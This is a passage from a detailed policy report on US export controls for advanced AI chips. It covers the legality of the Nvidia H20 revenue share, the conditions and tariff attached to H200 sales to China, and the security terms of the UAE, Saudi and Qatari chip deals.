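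The 15% charge would fail that test badly. BIS might do roughly the same work to review a $50 million H20 sale as a $5 billion one, but the payment would rise from $7.5 million to $750 million. Dong also cites *Trafigura Trading LLC v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court asked whether a charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports and how closely it matched the government's services.

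The constitutional argument may not cover the H20, because the chip ships from Taiwan and so may never be an article "exported from any State", even though the foreign direct product rule makes the sale subject to American licensing. Dong acknowledges that some cases limit the clause to goods that leave American soil, and that the Supreme Court hasn't directly decided the question. A court could reason that if the government treats a sale as an export for licensing, it should have to do the same for taxation, but that would stretch the clause's text.

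The statutory objection is therefore the stronger one for the H20. The fee ban applies to license applications regardless of where the chips ship from. The later 25% charge on the H200 raised different issues because those chips pass through the United States.

### Was the payment voluntary?

Officials described the payment as voluntary so that it would not count as a tax, according to Wealth Professional's *Trump secures 15% revenue share from Nvidia, AMD*. A true gift to the government is neither a tax nor a fee. Kress's belief that Nvidia could use its licenses without paying also gives the argument some support.

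Trump's remarks are the main evidence against the claim that the payments were voluntary. By his own account, he was setting a price for his approval, and the companies had little choice if they wanted to sell in China. Courts generally don't let the government make someone give up a constitutional protection in return for a benefit, even one it was free to refuse. They could apply the same reasoning to an export license if the Export Clause covered the sale.

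The defense also creates a practical problem for the government. If the licenses didn't depend on payment, the government couldn't collect from a company that changed its mind, and if they did, the fee ban was an obstacle. The arrangement was probably somewhere between the two, since Nvidia would need BIS's approval for further sales and had good reason to keep the president happy, whether or not anyone had written the 15% down. Such an expectation can be coercive, but it is hard to challenge because there is no document for a court to strike down.

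The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, said the administration seemed inclined to present the United States as a sort of business partner of the chipmakers, but the group still regarded the payment as an export tax. It warned that such a tax would encourage smuggling and sales through middlemen, because a buyer who avoids the licensed route also avoids the charge.

### Who could sue

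The companies that would have paid are the natural plaintiffs. IBM and U.S. Shoe paid and then sued to recover their money. But Nvidia and AMD wanted the licenses, and suing over $9 million would not have been worth antagonizing an administration that controlled billions of dollars in possible sales.

Other plaintiffs would need to establish standing by showing a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a court could remedy. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS from the usual route for challenging agency decisions, but Dong explains that courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency has broken a clear and specific prohibition in a statute. The fee ban is one of the few such prohibitions that apply to BIS.

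Dong lists many possible plaintiffs. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers now faced American competition, and cloud companies outside China could lose Chinese customers who had been renting their chips. American AI developers would compete against better-equipped Chinese rivals, and chip buyers elsewhere might face shortages. Dong argues that the payment caused all of these injuries, because Trump's statements suggest that the licenses would not have existed without it.

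For the H20, this is the weakest step in the argument. The administration had said in July that it would allow the sales, weeks before anyone publicly mentioned 15%, and Commerce issued licenses without a binding payment rule. A government lawyer could argue that Commerce would have issued the licenses anyway, so the payment didn't injure the competitors. It is also hard to show that only $60 million of H20 sales took business from a large cloud company or noticeably reduced the world's supply of chips.

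States avoid the problem of causation. California taxes part of Nvidia's income, so a payment to Washington that lowered that income would also lower the state's tax revenue. At California's corporate tax rate of 8.84%, the state would lose well under $1 million on a $9 million payment. Even a small, specific loss of revenue can support standing, but the state would first have to show that Nvidia had paid. In late January 2026, Dong was still urging someone to bring a case.

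On the available evidence, a revenue share that BIS required as a condition of a license would probably be unlawful, mainly because of the fee ban. But the August 2025 arrangement may never have become definite enough for a court to rule it unlawful.

### Why a security condition is different

None of the publicly known terms of the revenue share required Nvidia or AMD to adopt technical safeguards, such as verifying where the chips were, reporting how customers used them or limiting how many they could connect. BIS keeps licenses confidential, so one could contain such a term. But in the filing that reported its first H20 sales under the licenses, Nvidia mentioned "chip tracking and throttling mechanisms" only as something the government might require in the future. The company warned that such features could introduce vulnerabilities and reduce demand.

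The government would have had a much stronger legal case if it had asked for conditions on where the chips go or who uses them. The Export Control Reform Act allows BIS to license exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and such conditions serve those purposes directly. Nvidia says BIS has already imposed conditions on the use of its products in some countries that limit foreign companies' ability to build large clusters of chips and rent them out.

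A security condition isn't a tax just because it is expensive to meet. Suppose BIS required Nvidia to check the location of every H20 once a month, and the checks cost $9 million. Nvidia would spend as much as it might have owed under the revenue share, but none of the money would go to the Treasury, and the government would learn where the chips were. The fee ban would not apply, and neither would the Export Clause, even if the chips were shipped from California.

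A condition requiring location checks would also be harder to challenge in court than a fee. A sentence in the statute forbids the fee, but no similar sentence covers location checks. An exporter would have to show that BIS had exceeded its powers in some other way, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

Congress has more power to require security features than to charge for exports. It could repeal the fee ban, but it could not authorize a tax on chips exported from the United States without a constitutional amendment. It could require location verification through an ordinary statute.

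The fee ban could still complicate how the government pays for verification. If BIS ran its own system for locating chips and charged each license applicant for the cost, the charge might satisfy *U.S. Shoe* because it would pay for a real service. But it could also be a fee "in connection with" an application, which the act forbids even when the amount is fair. BIS would probably have to get funding from Congress or require chipmakers and their customers to carry out the checks at their own expense.

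## What conditions were attached to H200 sales to China?

After Beijing turned Chinese companies away from the H20, the Trump administration offered China a much stronger chip, the H200. It published many more conditions for the H200 than it had for the H20, including a limit on volume, checks on the buyer and an independent laboratory test. It also arranged to collect 25% through an import tariff. But none of these terms required Nvidia to add a feature to the chip or to check where it went after delivery.

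### From announcement to regulation

Trump announced the decision on December 8, 2025, after weeks of discussion with advisers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Trump wrote in *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (2025) that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China and other countries, and that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". He added that China's president, Xi Jinping, had responded positively. The post did not specify who would pay, on what amount or under which law. It also did not authorize any exports, since Nvidia still needed licenses.

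A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on January 13, 2026 made those licenses possible. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applications without the required certifications still faced a presumption of denial. The ceilings closely fit two existing products, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP just under 21,000.

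The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China directly from a factory in Taiwan, and for Chinese companies' data centers in most other countries. Tencent would therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia. That is odd for a security policy, because US officials would probably find it easier to inspect the site in Malaysia.

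### Supply, volume and buyers

Two of the certifications protect American customers. The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay any US order for any of its advanced chips, and that factory capacity that could serve US customers won't go to chips for China. The capacity condition is very hard to meet if read literally. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Blackwell chips with a process closely related to the H200's, so making new H200s for China could take capacity from Blackwell chips for American data centers. According to Pillsbury, Rep. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, also warned Commerce that a global memory shortage could make the conditions hard to meet. BIS approved sales anyway, so it evidently accepted a looser reading or was satisfied that there was spare supply.

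The volume limit is a simple ratio, calculated separately for each chip model:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

The count runs from the model's first US sales to the date of the application. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers to units shipped rather than TPP, but both measures give the same result for a single model. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American users, it could export up to 500,000 to China. A chip designed only for the Chinese market, as the H20 was, would normally have an allowance of zero. The rule thus discouraged Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the government's thresholds. But it set no fixed ceiling on China's computing power, because each model has its own allowance, which grows with American sales.

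Other certifications concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and must describe the physical security at the customer's site. It must obtain the customer's procedures for screening clients, which are meant to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips over the internet. It must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Unless BIS agrees otherwise, a cloud company that receives the chips may share the weights of models trained on them only with parties the exporter has disclosed.

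BIS says it will routinely check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but much of the information comes from the Chinese customer and reaches BIS through a company that wants to make the sale. BIS expected the policy to add about 100 license applications a year and only 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the list of requirements, which Pillsbury called onerous.

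### How the 25% became an import tariff

Trump proclaimed the tariff on January 14 in *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff took effect on January 15, the same day as the BIS rule.

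TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia would ordinarily have no reason to ship the chips to China through the United States. Under the BIS rule, however, only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, and the laboratory test must take place there. Because the chips enter the United States as imports, customs can charge 25% of their value.

The proclamation applies to chips in two narrow performance ranges. The first, a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, includes the H200. The second is even narrower and centers on the MI325X. Trump exempted chips for large US data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. The remaining chips are mostly those "not intended for use in the United States", as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*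 puts it. Importers can often get a duty refunded when they re-export the goods, which is called drawback, but the proclamation rules that out. Otherwise, Nvidia might have paid the tariff when the chips arrived and reclaimed it when they left for China.

The stated reason for the tariff was that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips and fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The tariff does little to reduce that dependence because it exempts most chips that stay in the country and applies to those passing through. The proclamation presents it as the first phase of a plan that could later include broader tariffs. But Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that it essentially carries out the 25% payment in Trump's December post, and the tariff's design supports that conclusion.

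A 25% tariff need not give the government 25% of sales, because customs value is usually based on what the importer paid. A university procurement result of October 21, 2026 listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan (roughly $65,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). If Nvidia had declared this value to US customs, the tariff would have been about $16,250 per chip, or $130,000 for an eight-chip server. The declared value was probably lower, because the university's price reflected a shortage in China and may have included a reseller's margin. If Nvidia had imported the chip for half the university's price, the tariff would have been $8,125, or 12.5% of what the university paid.

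Collecting the money at import also avoids the most direct legal objection to the H20 revenue share, because the Constitution bars taxes on exports but not on imports. A challenger could still argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax, since companies can hardly avoid it if they want a license to sell to China.

The tariff may have two gaps. First, customs rules let importers bring in goods for testing without paying duty, under a bond, if they re-export them within a set time. Pillsbury suggests that importers of AI chips might avoid the tariff this way, and the proclamation leaves such special provisions available. But an importer could struggle to argue that it had brought in a whole shipment for testing if the laboratory examined only a sample. The second gap is the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory. It is below BIS's ceilings for sales to China but outside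 both of the tariff's ranges.

### What the laboratory checks

The laboratory test is the only condition that involves examining the chip itself. For each shipment, a laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and built-in memory capacity are no higher than the exporter stated in its application. The laboratory can test a representative sample instead of every chip. The exporter must send BIS the laboratory's certificate before the chips leave the United States.

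BIS set fairly strict terms for the testing laboratory's independence. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It can't be controlled by a company from China or another arms-embargoed country, or have any financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

The test would catch an exporter that shipped a stronger chip under the H200's paperwork, or an H200 with extra memory. It is a sensible precaution, but Nvidia would risk far more than it could gain from such a fraud. Diversion is a more serious problem, and it happens after the test. The certificate would still be accurate if a chip passed the test in California, reached an approved customer in Shanghai and moved to a military laboratory a month later.

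The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), described the test as verifying a product's "performance and security". The regulation lists only performance specifications for the laboratory to confirm. It does not require the laboratory to look for signs of tampering, examine the chip's software or record serial numbers, which would at least help investigators trace a diverted chip.

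The test nevertheless brought the government fairly close to a technical requirement. Every licensed shipment had to stop in the United States for an independent inspection, and BIS had to receive the result before export. If BIS had also told the laboratories to confirm that each chip could report its location, the rule would have contained a hardware mandate for these sales. BIS could have added this check by amending the regulation, without a new statute.

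The rule doesn't require location verification, which would be harder to meet than the performance test. That test sets a maximum for the chip, so an exporter can pass it with an unmodified product. Location verification requires a working capability that someone keeps using for years after the sale. In China, they would have to do so despite a government that had already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking in the H20. BIS can check certifications by any method, which might include electronic location checks, but the rule doesn't require Nvidia to make such checks possible.

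### Beijing's limits and the end of shipments

Beijing resisted the sales from the start. According to Mayer Brown, Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s in January 2026, and officials called in companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that by then Sacks, the White House adviser who had argued for selling American chips in China, had already said Beijing was "rejecting" the H200.

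The US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. Several large internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

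Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. That was at least three times as many as Beijing had reportedly been willing to let in. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if Nvidia had exported all of these chips under the January rule, it would have needed to sell at least 1.2 million H200s in the United States to stay within the volume limit.

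The stockpile also shows that the laboratory test does not track chips after export. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had traveled through intermediaries and indirect routes. BIS could not determine from a pre-export certificate which chips were still in a Hong Kong warehouse, which had left, or who had received them. Regular location checks could have shown which chips had left and helped investigators begin to find out who received them.

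On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. She didn't say why Nvidia had stopped or whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

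The reported deliveries and sales are roughly consistent. If five companies had each received 10,000 chips at an average price of $48,000, sales would total $2.4 billion. The Hong Kong stockpile is too large to match that figure, because its 600,000 chips would be worth almost $29 billion at the same price. It is unclear who owns those chips or whether Nvidia has recorded them as sales.

Even $2.4 billion was only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, but it was about 40 times Nvidia's total licensed sales of the H20. A 25% tariff on the full amount would have raised $600 million, or less if Nvidia declared lower values at import.

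Kress also said Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no licensed Hopper sales to China. Her statement that shipments had stopped is stronger evidence, because Nvidia's previous forecast also assumed no revenue from data center chips in China, and the company then sold $2.4 billion worth. The backlog in Hong Kong would have given Nvidia little reason to send more, but BIS also issued tighter export rules that week, and Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

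### The argument over the sales

Albergotti (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that some White House officials believed the export controls had more or less failed. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had built world-class AI models despite the controls, and Huawei was improving its chips to fill the gap. The officials reasoned that Beijing had protected Huawei from competition by rejecting the H20. The H200 looked like a better compromise because it was weaker than Nvidia's newest chips but might be good enough for Beijing to allow it into China. Chinese developers would then keep building on American technology.

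Greg Allen, an adviser at CSIS, had made the opposite case to a Senate subcommittee shortly before the announcement. He argued that computing power was almost certainly America's largest advantage over China in AI, and that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been in China. He quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

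Both sides can therefore cite DeepSeek, but Allen's argument is stronger here. A company can build an excellent model with too few chips and still be held back by the shortage. Prices in China also support his argument. By the end of October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Beijing's import limits contributed to the increase, but buyers would not have faced such prices if Chinese chips had been good substitutes.

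Beijing's terms also undercut the administration's reasoning. Chinese companies could use the H200 for training, where domestic chips had yet to match it, while Huawei and other Chinese suppliers kept much of the inference market. The United States would therefore help Chinese developers with their hardest technical problem without taking much business from Huawei. Beijing had also learned that refusing an American chip could bring a better offer, since it received access to the H200 after turning down the H20.

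In Congress, critics doubted that checks on the buyer could work. Rep. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a January hearing that private Chinese companies buy chips for work that eventually helps the military. A customer could truthfully certify that it had no military users and still develop technology that the military later adopted. At the same hearing, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Congress to reverse the policy and replace it with lasting limits. Some lawmakers have since sought a statutory ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China.

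The small number of deliveries weakens the critics' case somewhat. Even 200,000 H200s would be a fifth of the million-chip cluster in Allen's example, and they would be divided among several companies. But the administration may not have needed the H200 to keep Chinese developers on American technology. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export limits. At list prices, those orders were worth over $35 billion, more than 14 times the H200 sales that Kress reported.

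## What did the Gulf chip deals promise, and what safeguards came with them?

The Trump administration offered the Gulf states better chips than it offered China. In May 2025 it agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy Nvidia's newest products in large numbers, and both countries promised to invest heavily in the United States. Officials said the chips came with strict security terms, but they have published few of those terms. In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licenses for the main Emirati buyer, so it could no longer use license conditions to impose security terms on that company's new purchases.

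### The May 2025 agreements

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, more than any other site outside the United States. The first gigawatt is a computing cluster called Stargate UAE. G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, is developing it with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

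The number of chips a gigawatt can support depends on how much power each chip needs. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, has announced a plan for about 27,000 Nvidia chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. At that ratio, Stargate UAE would hold about 320,000 chips and the full campus about 1.6 million.

G42 would build the campus, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers. The announcement reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers", so G42 might still run part of it. Reuters' sources said the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to the Arab Times. Reuters reported that a fifth of them would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, ordinary license applicants in the UAE would have shared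 about 50,000 H200s over three years.

In return, the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This was part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment pledge the UAE had made in March. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the two governments would set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress and would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States.

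The investment pledge averages $140 billion a year, far more than past investment. The White House put all Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. The matching promise is loosely worded, so the UAE could plausibly meet it by buying a minority stake in a data center that an American company was going to build anyway.

The White House valued its deals with Saudi Arabia at $600 billion. Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, launched that same month. It soon had partnerships with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Elon Musk's xAI, among others, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). In November 2025, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with the company, as Hancock (2026) recounts in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*.

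### From announcement to licenses

The May agreements did not authorize any exports. Chips for the UAE had needed a license since 2023, and the Commerce Department's restrictions held up the Abu Dhabi project for months, according to Firstpost. The first approval came in September and went to an American company, Microsoft, which received licenses to ship newer Blackwell GB300 chips equivalent to 60,400 Nvidia A100s to its Emirati data centers. Under the Biden administration, it had shipped the equivalent of 21,500 A100s.

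These figures look larger than they are because they are given in equivalents of the A100, a 2020 chip whose TPP of 4,992 is less than a third of the H200's. If Microsoft used TPP to calculate equivalence, the September licenses covered computing power equal to about 19,000 H200s.

G42 and Humain got their own approvals on November 19, 2025, during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That limit was about 6% of the number Humain had earlier that day said it wanted, and about a third of the yearly share Reuters had reported for G42.

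Commerce made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests officials announced the approvals before settling all the terms. G42 said its chips would run in a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of security controls it described as approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines (AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*).

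Up to this point, the government had expanded access gradually, first to an American operator and then to the two state-backed companies, which received a small part of what they wanted. Both companies had good reason to comply because they needed further approvals. After the joint working group met on March 26, 2026, the State Department linked continued Emirati access to "demonstrable security compliance" and said G42's controlled environment was already operating, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

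### The UAE's exemption from licensing

BIS changed the arrangement on July 10, 2026, with *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The rule kept the license requirement for AI chips going to the UAE but exempted approved recipients. The approved list covers the Emirati government's agencies, including the Ministry of Defense; G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42; and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). The rule sets no limit on quantity, but a shipment qualifies for the exemption only if the recipient and every end user are on the list.

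BIS also moved the UAE into a group of countries with easier access to many other sensitive goods, including some military items. The group otherwise consists of NATO members and other allies. The UAE is its only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate their restrictions (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Saudi Arabia is not in the group.

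The official reasons for easing the controls mostly concerned the wider relationship between the United States and the UAE. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support during the war with Iran and its renewed promise to match its data centers with investment in American ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* likewise described the new access as a reward for Emirati help in the war. The bureau praised the UAE's export control system but did not say how well G42 had met the terms of its licenses.

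BIS also valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. Unless that investment had grown almost thirtyfold since 2023, most of the figure must be pledges. The UAE may therefore have received a lasting regulatory benefit partly in return for money it has yet to spend.

The exemption also weakened the safeguards. Chips that G42 received under its 2025 license should remain subject to that license's terms, but new shipments are not. In their place, the July rule sets no requirements for physical security, reporting or location checks at G42's sites. G42 may have accepted such requirements in a private agreement, but the rule doesn't mention one.

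BIS also kept its controls on prohibited users and uses, which since November 2026 have included a limit on renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics fear China could end up renting G42's computing power. The limit partly addresses that fear, but regulators can enforce it only if they can find out who G42's customers are.

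Licensing had also given skeptical officials a regular chance to object. Administration officials had disagreed over licenses for companies like G42 because those companies might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system left no room for that debate. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule doesn't mention the Defense Department, which normally helps review export licenses.

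The strongest published check on G42 is a deadline of April 6, 2027. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply to keep their approval if they failed to "become U.S. companies" by then. BIS did not define the phrase, which could mean anything from incorporating in Delaware to selling control to American owners. The rule's binding text contains no nationality requirement. It ends both companies' approvals automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS", so BIS could extend them by notice even if both companies remained Emirati. The government agencies' approval has no end date.

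### Deliveries, and a deal with Qatar

In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due to start operating before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The Emirati ambassador, Al Otaiba (2025), had given the same schedule in his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. It is unclear how many of the authorized chips had arrived.

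By the end of August, AMD's MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Of the 84 megawatts that Humain plans to develop with Nvidia, 50 are for an American customer that it has not named (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Humain did not get the UAE's exemption, so BIS can still attach conditions to its licenses. Checks on customers are especially important for a company that sells computing power to users abroad.

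Commerce announced a third Gulf agreement on November 23, 2026. It will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with 100,000 for the state AI company, Qai, and 200,000 for data centers that American companies operate there. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) says that the deal, "like prior deals with other countries in the region", has requirements on physical access, remote access and customer screening. This announcement was more specific than the department's statement on G42 and Humain a year earlier, but it still listed only the topics that the requirements cover. Unlike the UAE's exemption, the Qatari deal has a published cap and a published split between local and American operators.

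### What the public knows about the safeguards

| Safeguard | What is public | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator nationality | The list of approved recipients in the UAE; the split of chips in Qatar | How the Abu Dhabi campus will divide its chips |
| Physical security | G42's general description of its controls | The standard BIS set, and any inspection results |
| Reporting | Commerce's statement that G42 and Humain must report | What they report, and how often |
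| Customer screening | A joint US-UAE promise to strengthen it | Which customers the terms exclude |
| Chinese equipment | No published term | Whether any license restricts it |
| Location checks | G42's plan to introduce them | Whether any license requires them |

Most of the detail about the safeguards comes from the companies. G42 says it restricts physical and electronic access to its controlled environment, screens staff, keeps logs and separates regulated equipment from other systems. It says these controls are aligned with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalog of security controls. That is a weaker commitment than the AI Diffusion Rule would have required. The rule's FedRAMP standard draws on the same catalog but requires yearly outside assessments, whereas a company can align its controls with the catalog's principles without anyone else confirming it.

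Microsoft gives some independent support to the claim that the licenses had real conditions. It says its September 2025 licenses were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards", and its president, Brad Smith, told the Financial Times that these covered cybersecurity and physical security. Microsoft has an interest in making its exports sound safe, but it also says it did substantial work to meet the conditions of its earlier licenses, issued under Biden. It seems unlikely to have invented this, since few companies got through that process.

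Microsoft and G42 also have a binding contract, signed in connection with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42. Microsoft says the contract requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on physical security, cybersecurity, export controls and customer screening. Smith said in November 2025 that G42 had made "enormous progress" on the systems it needed to comply with US law, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*.

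The evidence for a commitment on Chinese equipment is weaker. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations as part of the Microsoft deal. Neither Microsoft's summary of the contract nor the government's announcements about the Gulf licenses include that promise. A license could contain it, but the public has no way to tell.

G42 has gone furthest on location verification, announcing its "intent" to build a system that would show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. If it worked, the system would verify the chips' geolocation and use cryptography to track how much computing they do.

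The monitoring system was still only a plan in the spring of 2026. G42 calls it a "common operating picture", and the State Department said after the March meeting that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" one. G42 had used the same phrase in November 2025, when it said its license built on a common operating picture that the two countries had already developed. It may have meant a general understanding between the governments, but a reader could easily have concluded that the monitoring system already existed. G42 can change or abandon the system unless BIS has made it a requirement.

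### Who can check compliance

BIS has the main responsibility. It has promised to monitor G42, Humain and Qai continuously, and it keeps an export control officer in the UAE. The officer can visit a data center and compare the equipment with shipping records, but a visit shows only what is there that day. To detect a forbidden customer using the chips remotely, BIS would need the operator's records and some assurance that the operator had not altered them.

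American companies can check the sites they run. Microsoft may also be able to check G42's compliance with their contract, although as G42's shareholder and business partner it would have little to gain from publicizing a failure. Nvidia could examine how its customers use its chips. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to pay more attention to such checks after Jensen Huang's resignation.

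Outsiders can check little because licensing information is generally confidential, but Commerce could use the law's national-interest exception to publish at least the standard terms. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that supports the exports, recommended publicizing the requirements for G42 and Humain in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (Middle East Institute, 2026). The government has already published the security terms of the AI Diffusion Rule, and it could publish these requirements without revealing guard schedules or network designs.

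### Were the terms better than a general rule's?

Supporters can argue that bargaining produced safeguards that no general rule in force at the time required. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, an ordinary exporter did not have to make a foreign data center screen its staff or report on its chips. G42 had strong reasons to do both because it wanted more chips than any license had yet allowed it. It built its controlled environment under American guidance, and its plans for tracking chips go beyond what the old rule required. Officials could also adapt the terms to each company's history and ownership.

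This argument is right about the incentive, but its comparison leaves out the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have offered G42 a similar bargain and which the administration itself had set aside. BIS never tested that rule's security terms, so they might have proved unworkable. But they were public and would have applied to every company that wanted the same status.

Critics can argue that nobody should rely on terms they can't read. BIS can quietly waive even a strict condition if it is secret. Other countries can't copy it, and chipmakers can't design products to meet it. Congress also can't easily judge whether a statutory requirement would add anything. The July 2026 rule makes this the stronger argument in the UAE's case. Within eight months of announcing "rigorous" license conditions for G42, BIS exempted the company from licensing and did not say which conditions, if any, would continue.

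The 2025 licenses probably improved security at the sites they covered, but the safeguards depended on the U.S. government's willingness to keep withholding chips. The government gave up much of that leverage once it wanted to reward the UAE for reasons largely unrelated to chip security, such as help in a war. It would regain some leverage in April 2027 if it let G42's approval expire.

### Emirati money and the Trump family's business

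The UAE's financial ties to the president's family have also raised the question of why the government treated the country so favorably. Much of the dispute concerns MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment firm that has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. MGX bought a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid with USD1, a stablecoin from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. A stablecoin's issuer promises to redeem each digital token for a fixed amount of money, here one dollar, and can invest the dollars it holds in reserve and keep the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion in reserves would earn $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation.

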